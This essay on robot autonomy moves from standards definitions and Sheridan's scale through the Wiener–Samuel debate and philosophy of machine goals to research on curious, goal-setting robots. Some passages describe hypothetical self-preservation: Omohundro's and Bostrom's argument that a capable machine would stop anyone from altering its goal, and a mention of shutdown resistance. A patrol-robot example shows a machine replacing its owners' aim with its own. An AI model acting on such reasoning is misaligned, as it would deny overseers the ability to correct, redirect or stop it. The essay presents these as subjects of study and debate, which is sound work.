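# Robots that direct themselves: autonomy, anonymity and who may intervene

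## What does it mean for a machine to direct itself?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of software. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard vocabulary for artificial intelligence (AI), adds that a robot performs "intended tasks" but does not specify who intends them. In most factories and homes, an engineer or owner decides what the robot is for. But people have been handing robots more of the decisions about how to carry out that purpose. An operator who used to steer may now give only a destination or a general aim, and a few research systems also choose some of their goals.

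A machine that directs itself is usually called autonomous, from the Greek for living under one's own laws. The word covers two different abilities. Operational autonomy is the ability to carry out a task set by someone else without human input while the task runs. Goal autonomy is the ability to choose or revise the goals the machine pursues, and not only the means. A robot vacuum cleaner has considerable operational autonomy because it cleans the assigned floor unaided, but it has no goal autonomy because it cannot judge whether the floor should be clean.

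Official definitions disagree about whether a machine needs goal autonomy or only operational autonomy to be called autonomous. ISO/IEC calls a system autonomous if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. It calls a system automated if it only functions without human intervention under specified conditions. This distinction is close to the one between goal and operational autonomy, but doesn't match it exactly. A robot mower that extended its own rounds to the neighbour's lawn would count as autonomous because it had changed its domain of use, even though its goal stayed the same.

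bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute for digital transformation, sets this definition beside several others and finds that they contradict it. The German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous only if it reaches a *predetermined* goal without human control or detailed programming. The American standards institute NIST likewise has the goals come from human operators, or from another system. The European Union's machinery regulation of 2023 asks for less still: "autonomous mobile machinery" needs a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. The same warehouse truck can therefore be autonomous under the European regulation and merely automated under the international standard. Where a law or a sales brochure describes a robot as autonomous, the operational sense is the safer reading.

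### Sheridan's scale

Engineers have long measured operational autonomy with a ladder that began under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person and a computer could divide the control of remote vehicles that search for objects under water and recover them. Their ladder, which now usually goes by Sheridan's name, has ten levels. In the version that *Autonomy*, an online survey for researchers in human-robot interaction, reproduces, they amount to this:

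1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lays out all the possible actions.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out that one if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then goes ahead.
7. It acts first and must report afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports if it decides to.
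10. It makes every decision and acts on it, taking no notice of the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters because an operator who is asleep, busy or out of reach blocks the action at level 5 but not at level 6. From level 7 upward, the operator finds out afterwards, if at all.

People still picture autonomy as a line with a human at one end and a machine at the other. BSI (2024), the British standards body, defined autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control in a draft vocabulary for the future flight sector. Such a scale may be enough for a quick comparison of two simple machines, but it hides too much about most robots, because a robot performs several tasks at once and a person may control some of them and not others. *Autonomy* reports Miller and Parasuraman's argument that the levels fit a single subtask much better than a whole job, and that a figure for the whole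 job is an average. That average may not describe anything the robot does. If a robot drives itself (level 7) to places that a person picks without any help (level 1), it averages level 4, at which a computer recommends one action and waits.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, replaces Sheridan's single ladder with a separate range, from fully manual to fully automatic, for each of four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). A system can then be highly automatic in watching and entirely manual in acting, as a burglar alarm with a human guard is. Another measure is neglect tolerance, the length of time a person can leave a mobile robot alone. One can time it with a watch, but a simple machine can score as well as a sophisticated one. If the measure were extended beyond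 mobile robots, a fire alarm would score higher than almost any of them.

None of these repairs addresses the machine's goal. Each level on Sheridan's scale describes who proposes, approves or is told about an action. A machine at level 10 could act all day without supervision and still pursue exactly the aim its owner gave it, while a machine at level 5 could keep forming new aims of its own but need permission each time it acted on one.

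### Six forms of autonomy

*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) examines how researchers use the word "autonomy" in 500 full papers from four leading venues in the field, all with a word beginning "auton-" in the title, abstract or keywords. In 238 of them, the word was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 contained a stated or implied definition, and in 178 of those, about three quarters, the definition was operational.

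Kim and colleagues object to the assumption in older scales that 90 per cent human involvement leaves 10 per cent for the robot. An operator may be just as busy commanding a swarm of drones as driving a telepresence robot (a video call on wheels), but the drones contribute a great deal of purposeful behaviour of their own, while the telepresence robot contributes none. At the other extreme, a robot that wanders at random has no human operator and no purpose. Human and robot involvement therefore need separate axes. Confusing the two also makes experiments hard to compare. One study found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy rises and another found that they trust it less, but Kim and colleagues suspect that the first measured how little a human intervened and the second measured how clever the robot was.

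Their taxonomy has six forms, with the number of papers that used each. Some papers used more than one.

| Form | What it measures | Example | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | How far the operator stays out of it while the robot runs | A robot vacuum cleans its area unaided | 178 |
| Intentional | How far the robot acts towards a goal that it represents internally | A game-playing robot picks the moves most likely to win | 3 |
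| Shared | How far operator and robot both direct the work | An arm takes items off a shelf while a person sets its direction and speed | 49 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of the behaviour nobody specified in advance | A robot receives a destination and finds its own path | 18 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides and learns | A robot weighs right and wrong before it acts | 34 |
| Physical | How freely the robot moves, and how long its energy lasts | A drone recharges itself and flies on | 4 |

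The counts for the rarer forms of autonomy are uncertain. Four annotators agreed on a procedure using 40 papers, then one person classified each remaining paper and consulted the others only about doubtful cases. Even with a fair number of mistakes, there would still be a large gap between operational autonomy and the other forms.

Some of the forms are easier to define than to measure. Shared autonomy can be observed, because both parties either act at once or take turns, as when someone carries a robot vacuum from room to room and it cleans each one alone. Non-deterministic autonomy is harder to measure. Kim and colleagues consider counting the conditional statements in a robot's code, or the variety of places in which it can run, but concede that on any such measure the program still determines what the robot does in a given situation. The term refers to particular behaviour that nobody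 wrote down beforehand. bidt also emphasises this feature, because it means that even the developers cannot always predict what the system will do.

Intentional autonomy resembles goal autonomy but is weaker. Kim and colleagues write of goals that are internal to the robot rather than imposed from outside, but they require only that the robot have a goal and some internal representation of it that keeps its behaviour on target. The game-playing robot meets this test, although it did not choose winning as its goal. Cognitive autonomy covers some of what goal autonomy requires, since it includes setting goals as well as achieving them. It even includes disregarding human commands, an ability used in only one of the 500 papers. The taxonomy therefore has no separate category for where a robot's goals come from, and researchers in this field have mostly studied robots for which that question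 did not arise.

### One patrol robot, four stages

An imaginary robot that patrols an office building at night shows how the question comes up by degrees.

At first, a guard steers the robot with a joystick and watches through its camera. The guard decides every turn and stop, and judges whether the figure on the stairs is a burglar or a cleaner. If the guard leaves the controls, the robot stands still.

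Later the guard instead sets a route through the lobby, server room and loading bay, with the robot due back by two o'clock. The robot drives itself and gets around a chair someone left in the corridor, so it has considerable operational autonomy during the round. A person still decides where it goes and when, what it should report, and how to respond.

Then the guard stops specifying routes and gives the robot an aim, "keep the building safe", which it has to plan how to meet. It may visit the loading bay four times a night because the door there has twice stood open, skip the empty third floor, and return to its charger at midnight to have enough power for the small hours. Nobody typed in these instrumental goals, which the robot pursues because they help with something else. Its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, still comes from the guard. People also set the limits, such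 as whether the robot may lock a door, follow a visitor or call the police. They can define "safe" too, but they may fail to do so. With an aim this loose, the robot has to decide whether a propped-open fire door is a hazard or a convenience, so it chooses a little of the end as well as the means.

In the last stage, the robot changes its own aim. It might replace the safety of the building with the safety of the people inside, and let a thief leave with a laptop rather than risk a scuffle at the exit. Or it might adopt a less related aim and spend its nights mapping the ventilation shafts. The decisions left to people are now outside the robot's planning. If someone has taken care to preserve them, people can still decide whether to run such a machine at all, where it may go, which aims are off limits, whether to accept the new aim, and whether to switch the robot off.

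Sheridan's ladder is useful again here if we apply it to a robot's aims instead of its actions. A robot that proposes a new aim and waits for consent is at level 5, while one that adopts the aim and reports it afterwards is at level 7. This difference matters more than how well either robot drives, but it may be hard for a passer-by to see. Someone who notices that the robot has stopped visiting the basement cannot tell from that alone whether it has a better plan for the same aim or a different aim.

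### Ways to intervene

An intervention is any human act that changes what a running machine does. The mildest is a correction, which changes the robot's instructions while it keeps running, as when the guard adds the basement to the route or marks the cleaners as harmless. In an override, the guard replaces the robot's choice with another, for instance by taking the joystick as the robot heads for the stairs. A pause is a short halt that ends by itself or on command. A shutdown switches the robot off but allows it to be restarted, while retirement takes it out of use permanently.

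While the guard is steering, intervening hardly differs from ordinary driving, but the difference grows as the robot takes on more. Overriding one turn does little to a robot that plans, since it may find another way to the same place, and the guard would do better to correct its aim. Even that may not last if the robot can revise its aims, because it could revise the corrected one too. Such a robot might also show shutdown resistance, which is behaviour that keeps it running after someone has told it, or is about to tell it, to stop.

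It also matters who intervenes. The developer built the machine, the owner has it as property, the operator runs it at the time, and a bystander is only near it or affected by it. Authority to intervene is a recognised right to stop or redirect the machine, which is separate from the technical ability to do so. For example, a visitor can press the red button on the patrol robot's back without having the right to, while the owner of the building may have the right but be unable to reach the button at night.

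Anyone who wants to stop a particular robot or complain about it must also be able to identify it. Robots in a group are anonymous among themselves, or indistinguishable, when they have no identifiers to tell them apart. A robot is anonymous towards people, or untraceable, when outsiders cannot find out who made, owns or directs it.

Three questions remain: whether a machine can have goals of its own, whether we can identify a machine and its owner, and who may stop it.

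## Can a machine have ends of its own?

In 1960 the journal *Science* published opposing articles on whether machines could depart from their makers' purposes. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in May that people might lose control of machines that learn. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in September that a machine has no will and only carries out its makers' intentions. Samuel knew the technology at first hand, because he had written IBM's program that learned to play checkers (draughts), and Wiener's main example was a program of that kind.

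### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) offered a checkers program as a counterexample to the common belief that nothing could come out of a machine unless somebody had put it in, from which many people concluded that a machine would always remain open to human interference. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and plays the move with the best score. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the won games, and then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the end game because it used the same strategy throughout, but its tactics could be quite unforeseen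 and it had found the detailed weights for itself.

Wiener worried as much about speed as about originality. To stop a machine in time, a person needs a way to stop it and enough information to see that it should be stopped. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals from them about where his limbs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have halted production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win a real war by the game's scoring but lose the country, if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted.

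His argument comes to this:

1. A machine that learns can arrive at strategies that its makers did not foresee and cannot quickly understand.
2. It may act faster than people can gather the information they would need to interfere.
3. It pursues the purpose that people put into it, which may be a poor imitation of the purpose they really have.
4. Therefore people cannot count on correcting a bad purpose once the machine is running, and had better be sure of it beforehand.

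None of this requires the machine to have a will. The bottle factory pursues exactly the aim its owner gave it, and the owner asked for the wrong thing. Wiener went further in a passage on slavery. He wrote that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated duller Roman owners. But the Greeks had wishes of their own before anybody enslaved them. Wiener did not show that a machine would acquire wishes by becoming more intelligent, so in making the comparison he assumed what Samuel denied.

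Samuel's reply survives in a much-quoted passage, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from the occasional malfunction. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. A machine does nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Any intention it seems to show is therefore the programmer's, or a subsidiary one that it derived from the programmer's intentions by the programmer's rules.
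3. Having a will takes more than borrowed and derived intentions.
4. Therefore a machine has no will.

Samuel's argument depends on the third premise, though he left it unstated. The "subsidiary" intentions are now called instrumental goals, such as the patrol robot's extra visits to the loading bay. Samuel could accept any number of these, however surprising, and still hold that the final goal came from a person.

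The claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in is true in the sense that the program and its data together determine what the machine does, but false if it means that the programmer knew what would come out. Samuel gave his program the goal of winning and a method of improving, since he could not have given it a better game than he could play himself. His argument therefore does not refute Wiener's, because a machine without a will can still pursue a badly chosen aim faster than anyone can stop it.

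A 1960 newspaper report, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, said that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. Samuel (1962) also said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the new field was no threat to man, and added that people ought, as a matter of justice, to delegate some perplexing problems to machines. Wiener blamed people rather than machines. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who do not realise what a machine can and cannot do.

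Samuel and Wiener were closer in their views than either admitted. In draft comments on a paper Wiener had written in 1952, Samuel (1981) picked out a sentence in which Wiener attributed the dangers of machines to human stupidity and not to any "independent will". Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid, although computers had become far more complex. He contrasted this sensible early Wiener with the later one, whom he accused of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Yet Wiener's bottle factory example from 1960 illustrates the 1952 sentence very well.

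Samuel also argued in his 1960 reply that anyone who thinks a machine could have a will must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. This leaves out the possibility that people are mechanical *and* have wills. If a brain that runs on physical causes can have purposes of its own, then running on physical causes does not rule out a machine having them too, and Samuel would need some other difference between brains and machines. Later philosophers have mostly looked for that difference in where the goals come from.

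### Does a machine own the goals that engineers give it?

Haselager, in *Robotics, Philosophy and the Problems of Autonomy* (2005), observed that roboticists used "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, while philosophers used it to mean goal autonomy. He proposed that both should ask what makes a goal one's own, and answered that a creature's goals are its own because of its continuing effort to keep its body stable. A hungry fox looks for food because it will otherwise die, and nobody has to assign it the task. The patrol robot also returns to its charger, but it does so to finish the guard's round, and if its battery runs flat it just stops in the corridor until morning.

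This is a reason to doubt that the robots people usually build have ends of their own, but it doesn't rule out a machine whose survival depends on what it does. Bodily need may also explain why hunger is the fox's own, but people adopt causes that do nothing for the body, or even die for them, and those ends are hardly less their own.

A stronger objection would apply to any engineered machine, however lifelike. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä note a weakness in the usual case against robots as moral agents. Philosophers name a capacity that robots lack, such as feeling or the ability to suffer, and roboticists promise to build it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that engineers succeed in building a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that the robot might still not be autonomous, because of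 how it came to have them.

They take the idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagined two philosophy professors. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought over for years. Their dean wants a second Ann, so he has Beth secretly brainwashed to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now enjoys the long hours and approves of them whenever she reflects on her life. The two women are alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, so autonomy must depend partly on a person's history.

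Unlike Beth, a robot never had an earlier set of values to lose. Mele addresses this difference with another case, in which a devil creates an agent with certain values already in place. The devil overrides no earlier values, because the agent did not exist before, but Mele still counts the implanted values as compelled if the agent cannot shed them. By shedding a value he means getting rid of it or greatly weakening it. A value is practically unsheddable when the agent's psychology prevents the agent from voluntarily bringing about the conditions for shedding it.

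Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to learning robots. Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and a designer has to supply the function that calculates the reward. Without such an objective, the robot has no motive to do anything, including learn. So even if a robot learns most of its preferences from experience and surprises its designers, its learning still depends on an objective that they installed and that it seems unable to get rid of. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot did not acquire this basic preference autonomously and is not fully responsible for the actions that stem from it.

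An obvious objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Babies are born wanting warmth, food and company, and their parents spend years teaching them to want other things. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that whether outside influence undermines autonomy depends on the kind of influence, and they think programming is more like Beth's brainwashing than like growing up. They give the example of a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows sick of the killing and ends up as a peace activist. They suggest that it is hard even to imagine the same story about a robot.

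The answer only partly works. Hakli and Mäkelä accept Mele's view that a value can be compelled even if no intelligent being put it there. But then evolution can compel values just as a programmer can, and a person's dislike of pain looks much like a value programmed into a robot. The difference between people and robots also can't rest only on whether they can shed their values, since a mother who could not stop loving her child if she tried is not obviously less autonomous for that.

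Their assumptions about the robot are also in tension. They begin by supposing that it can reflect on its values and adopt those with the best reasons behind them, but end by supposing that it cannot shed the ones it started with. Their argument would not apply to a robot that could shed its original values, as the mercenary did. It is therefore strongest against machines with a fixed reward function, and much weaker as a claim about every machine that engineers could ever make.

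The ability to refuse matters in a similar way in discussions of software. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019) contrasts a human artist, who can decide not to make art, with a program that has no choice but to generate pictures. The patrol robot at its third stage is in the same position as the program, because it can skip the third floor but cannot choose a different job.

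### Autonomy as control, in degrees

In *Autonomy*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Michael Wheeler focuses more on how far a machine governs itself now than on where its goals came from. He argues that self-government, for a machine, means controlling its own behaviour, and that a machine lacks autonomy to the extent that outside forces control it instead. (The online survey that reproduces Sheridan's ladder is also called *Autonomy* but is a separate work.)

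Control in this sense does not require freedom from outside causes. A footballer taking a free kick cannot control the wind, but a good one allows for it and may even use it to bend the ball into the net. People can also give up control on purpose, as tennis players do when they spin a racquet to decide who serves. Someone can steer a self-controlling agent by arranging its surroundings, as a shopkeeper steers customers by moving the bread to the back of the shop, without destroying the agent's basic claim to autonomy.

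To turn this into something like a measure, Wheeler borrows three aspects of control from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Each comes in degrees:

- how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, so that two agents identical at the start may come to act differently;
- how far those mechanisms arise from within the agent instead of from an outside design;
- how far the agent can reflect on the mechanisms and change them selectively.

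A well-known computer simulation by Craig Reynolds illustrates the second, self-organisation. Each virtual bird follows three simple rules, which amount to keeping clear of its neighbours, staying near them and matching their speed. The birds form a flock that holds together around obstacles, although no rule describes a flock and no bird leads it. Self-organisation also occurs in slime moulds and some chemical reactions, so Wheeler does not treat it as enough for autonomy.

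A machine can have each of Boden's three aspects of autonomy to a different degree. Samuel's checkers program would have the first to some degree, since its past games altered its play. It would have little of the third, because it could improve how it judged a position but could not evaluate whether checkers was worth playing. The patrol robot would have much more of the third in its last stage, when it replaces the goal of keeping the building safe with that of keeping the people inside safe.

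Samuel's dilemma loses its force on this approach. Boden builds her account entirely out of mechanisms, and Wheeler points out that the same idea could explain human autonomy, with people as biological machines. Boden's account also handles the objection about genes and upbringing better than Mele's does, because outside design reduces autonomy on one of three dimensions, for people and robots alike, and does not remove the other two.

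But Wheeler thinks that Boden's account falls short of full autonomy. He argues that an artificial superintelligence could have goals of its own that diverge from humanity's only if it could arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in the light of experience. Explaining what makes the plan the agent's own, he thinks, presumably requires an account of the self. Philosophers often define the self partly by a set of pro-attitudes, meaning the values, desires and beliefs by which an agent approves of some things over others. A fully autonomous agent could add new pro-attitudes to the set in response to experience. Wheeler offers this as an example of how science might make gradual progress on such questions.

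Hakli and Mäkelä would object that a score based only on present control cannot distinguish Beth from Ann, since Beth's new values respond to reflection just as Ann's do. Boden's first two axes take some account of the past, but they would treat Beth's brainwashing as reducing her autonomy, whereas Mele treats it as disqualifying. The graded view seems better for robots because it can describe a machine that starts with engineered goals and gradually changes them. An account that classifies the machine the same way at the start and end of that process leaves out this change. However, the graded view does not provide a threshold, and Wheeler does not name one.

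### Would a capable machine change its final goals?

A machine that could revise its final goals would have a much better claim to them, but according to an influential line of thought, a capable machine would refuse to revise them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent can foresee that its altered self would destroy the books it now cares about, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling it goal-content integrity. Both treat protecting one's goals as an instrumental goal, alongside self-preservation.

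A little decision theory shows why. Let U measure how well things go by the machine's present goal, and let V do the same for some other goal. Call the plan that gives the highest expected U the U-plan, and the plan the machine would follow after switching to V the V-plan. Then

expected U under the U-plan ≥ expected U under the V-plan,

simply because the U-plan is the best available plan for U. A machine that judges the switch by U never gains from it, and loses whenever the V-plan does worse by U. This holds only if a goal affects the world through the machine's actions alone. Bostrom notes an exception for machines whose goals others can inspect. Such a machine might do well to acquire a real commitment to keeping its promises, because others would then make bargains with it that they would otherwise refuse.

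Put in words, the argument has three premises:

1. The machine has a final goal whose content stays the same while the machine learns about the world.
2. It judges every option, including a change of final goal, by the goal it has now.
3. By that standard, changing the goal nearly always turns out worse.

If all three hold, a capable machine will keep its final goal and try to stop anyone else from altering it.

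Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), rejects the first. He argues that the usual view rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a machine with general intelligence may well modify its final goal as it comes to understand the world better. The patrol robot suggests how this might happen. When its guard told it to keep the building safe, it had a crude idea of safety as locked doors and empty corridors. Later it learns about fires and about people who faint in lifts, and it comes to see locked doors as dangerous, so it is now aiming at something different even though its goal is worded the same way.

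A defender of Omohundro and Bostrom could say that the robot has only found out what its goal meant all along. That is plausible if the guard would agree with the new reading, but less so if the robot concludes that the building is safest with nobody in it. Someone would then have to say which reading was the original goal, and a word as vague as "safe" may not settle it. The first premise is much more secure for a machine that consults a precise, separately stored formula than for one that works from an instruction in ordinary language.

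In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon attack a related assumption, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They argue that this is credible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But the fear that a superintelligent machine would escape human control depends, they argue, on general intelligence, and a generally intelligent machine could think about its ends as well. The two claims therefore cannot be used together in one argument for catastrophe. Their objection also counts against the second premise in the dispute over fixed goals, since a machine able to question its goal need not treat that goal as the final standard for its decisions. They accept that merely instrumental systems could still do great damage if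 people designed or used them badly.

Bostrom's side has a good answer here too, which is that being able to think about a goal doesn't give an agent a reason to drop it. A kind person can understand what it would be like to enjoy cruelty without being drawn to it. If reasons to act always start from something the agent already wants, as David Hume held, then reflection alone will not supply a new final goal. It might do so if some ends are worth having regardless of what the agent wants. Philosophers have argued about this question in the human case for centuries, and it is no easier to answer for machines.

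Neither reply disputes the third premise, which the inequality supports well enough. The disagreement is over whether real machines will resemble the agent in the inequality. Omohundro, Bostrom, Totschnig, and Müller and Cannon all argue from how an imagined agent would reason.

The answer also affects Hakli and Mäkelä's case. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a capable machine might be able to rewrite its reward function and still never want to. Its own psychology would keep it from shedding the goal, which is what Mele means by unsheddable. Greater intelligence would then not free the machine from the goal its designers chose, and if they had chosen badly, Wiener's warning would apply. If Totschnig is right, a machine could come to own its ends, but its makers could no longer rely on having given it the right purpose at the start.

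### Ends, consciousness and responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä list the capacities that philosophers have proposed as necessary for moral agency. They put setting goals under autonomy, consciousness under sentience (the capacity to feel), and awareness of responsibility under the understanding of norms. People tend to run the three together, and suppose that a robot with goals of its own must also feel something and can take the blame.

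Hakli and Mäkelä grant their imaginary robot consciousness and still doubt its autonomy, so consciousness does not guarantee ends of one's own in their sense. Whether a machine could have its own ends without being conscious is less clear. Boden describes her first two aspects of control without mentioning experience. The clearest examples of her third come from conscious human thought, but an unconscious program can also inspect and rewrite its own rules. Wheeler leaves open whether planning a life requires consciousness. When the patrol robot gives up its rounds to map the ventilation shafts, its behavior is therefore evidence of how it selects aims, but very little evidence of whether it feels anything.

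Responsibility requires more than having ends of one's own. A dog has wants that nobody programmed, and probably feels a good deal, but courts don't hold it responsible for theft. Hakli and Mäkelä hold that a responsible agent must be at least somewhat autonomous. Other philosophers they discuss add further conditions, and a robot that passes the test for having its own ends might meet none of them. Daniel Dennett requires higher-order intentionality, which includes having beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. Raffaele Rodogno requires moral feelings and a grasp of when they are appropriate. Robert Sparrow doubts that anyone can hold a robot responsible if it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

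What people would owe such a robot is a separate question, but John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim argue that a truly autonomous machine would have some claim to respect. Hakli and Mäkelä end with the odd possibility that a robot could fall short as a moral agent by being too good at acting morally. Morality matters to people partly because they are weak and have to struggle to do the right thing, and a tireless, perfectly consistent machine might never have to.

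## How do robots come to set their own goals?

Arguments about machines with their own goals mostly concern imaginary machines, but researchers have built robots that choose goals in a limited way. Usually the robot chooses what to practise, such as biting a toy or stacking a block. Engineers took up the idea because reinforcement learning requires a designer to supply the reward function. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) points out that a designer can write one by hand for a task or two, but a robot that learns all its life might need thousands.

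Infants learn without anyone writing such a list. They play with keys, magazines and flowers, often in preference to the toys that adults hand them, and the skills they pick up later help with tasks that nobody foresaw. Psychologists call this drive to play intrinsic motivation, because the activity is its own reward. Roboticists have borrowed the term. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what the learning agent observes during its lifetime. A warehouse robot has an extrinsic reward if it earns a point whenever a parcel reaches the right shelf, and an intrinsic one if it earns a point for getting better at predicting how parcels slide.

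### From surprise to progress

The simplest way to make a robot curious is to reward it for surprise. Its software predicts what each action will do, and the robot prefers the actions whose results it expects to predict least accurately. Oudeyer and colleagues explain why this goes wrong outside a tidy laboratory. If the robot runs fast into a wall, it bounces off in a direction it can't predict, because predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the wall and its own body. The robot may therefore keep running into the wall, which teaches it nothing and could damage it.

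Their remedy was to reward the robot for a fall in prediction error. The bounce remains just as unpredictable after a hundred collisions, so it soon stops earning a reward. An action that the robot has already mastered earns none either. But the software has to compare errors within the same kind of activity. When a robot switches from a hard activity, such as gripping, to an easy one, such as watching a still object, its average error drops at once although it has learned nothing. If the software counted this drop as progress, the robot would keep switching activities.

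The Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity method sorts a robot's experiences into groups. It starts with one group and splits any group that grows too large, so that the outcomes within each new group are as similar as possible. Each group has its own predictor and a running list of its errors. Before acting, the robot considers several possible actions, uses the lists to estimate which one belongs to the group where prediction error is falling fastest, and usually picks that action.

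The first test used a simulated robot that could drive around and make sounds, with a toy nearby. At some pitches, the distance to the toy was easy to predict. At others, it depended on the robot's motor speeds in a way that took time to learn, and in a third range it was unlearnable. The robot began with the easy pitches, moved on to the harder ones and avoided the unlearnable ones. For roughly the first 3,000 actions, a robot acting at random had learned more about the harder range, because the curious robot was still exploring the easy pitches. But over 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned the harder range about 2.6 times as fast.

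### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a real robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat with some toys. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite. Five numbers set the direction of its head, the angle and strength of the bash, and the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. Nothing in its software linked biting to the toy it could bite.

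In the run described most fully, AIBO began by acting at random. It then spent a while just looking around, then biting in all directions, then bashing without looking at anything in particular. Later it concentrated on looking around one of the toys, then repeatedly bit the toy it could bite, and finally learned to bash the one that would swing.

Each run on the real robot took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from the recordings and ran the simulation 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of regular, successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78 per cent of runs. In only 34 per cent of runs did it follow the whole sequence of looking, then clumsy attempts, then successful ones. The simulation modelled a single play mat on which every toy came to rest before the next action. A living room would be much harder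 to learn, because a cup that is knocked over stays knocked over.

Nobody rewarded AIBO for biting toys, but biting was not its goal either, if a goal is an outcome that the robot represents and tries to bring about. It chose actions that it expected to improve its predictions, and became skilled at biting as a by-product. Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledged this gap and called whether goals could emerge from such a system one of the most challenging questions in the field.

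### Practising where progress is greatest

Other systems have explicit goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", because they generate and pursue their own goals. They define a goal as a pair,

g = (z, R),

where z is a compact description of an outcome and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm, z might be a position on the table for a wooden block. R could then be 1 if the block ends up within a centimetre of that position and 0 if it doesn't.

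The agent goes round a loop:

1. It observes the situation it is starting from.
2. It picks a goal.
3. It acts towards the goal and stores what happened.
4. It scores the attempt with the goal's own R.
5. It uses the result to improve its skill and to update its estimate of which goals deserve practice.

The software can learn even from a failed attempt. If the arm was supposed to move the block left but knocked it right, the software can relabel the attempt as a successful move to the right.

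The robot directs itself mainly at step 2. It can't practise everything, because some goals are trivial, some are impossible, and others become possible only after it has mastered something easier. A common solution is to use learning progress again, but to measure it by success at goals instead of accuracy of prediction. In a simple version, the learning progress for goal *i* is

LPᵢ = | recent success rate − earlier success rate |

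and the robot picks each goal with a probability proportional to its progress:

pᵢ = LPᵢ / (LP₁ + LP₂ + … + LPₙ).

Suppose that the arm has three possible goals.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance of being picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touch the block | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 4.8% |
| Throw the block into a distant bin | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% |
| Stack the block on another | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 95.2% |

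The total progress is 0.21, so the arm spends about 95 per cent of its attempts on stacking (0.20 ÷ 0.21). It has little left to learn about touching the block and is making no progress at throwing it. When its stacking stops improving, it will spend more of its attempts on other goals.

Throwing might become learnable once the arm has a better grip, but under this rule alone the arm would never try it and so could not detect the change. A designer can fix this by having the robot choose some actions at random, as Oudeyer and colleagues did with 15 per cent of their simulated robot's actions. With the same share here, 5 per cent of the attempts would go to throwing and about 86 per cent to stacking.

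The vertical bars in the formula make a decline count as much as an improvement. If a worn joint cut the success rate for touching the block from 0.96 to 0.70, that goal would score 0.26 and the arm would go back to practising it. But the bars also make measurement error look like progress. If a goal succeeds half the time by luck and the robot compares two batches of 20 attempts, the success rates will differ by about 0.13 on average. That is more than half the score for stacking, although the robot is learning nothing. Larger batches reduce the error, but the robot then takes longer to notice real progress.

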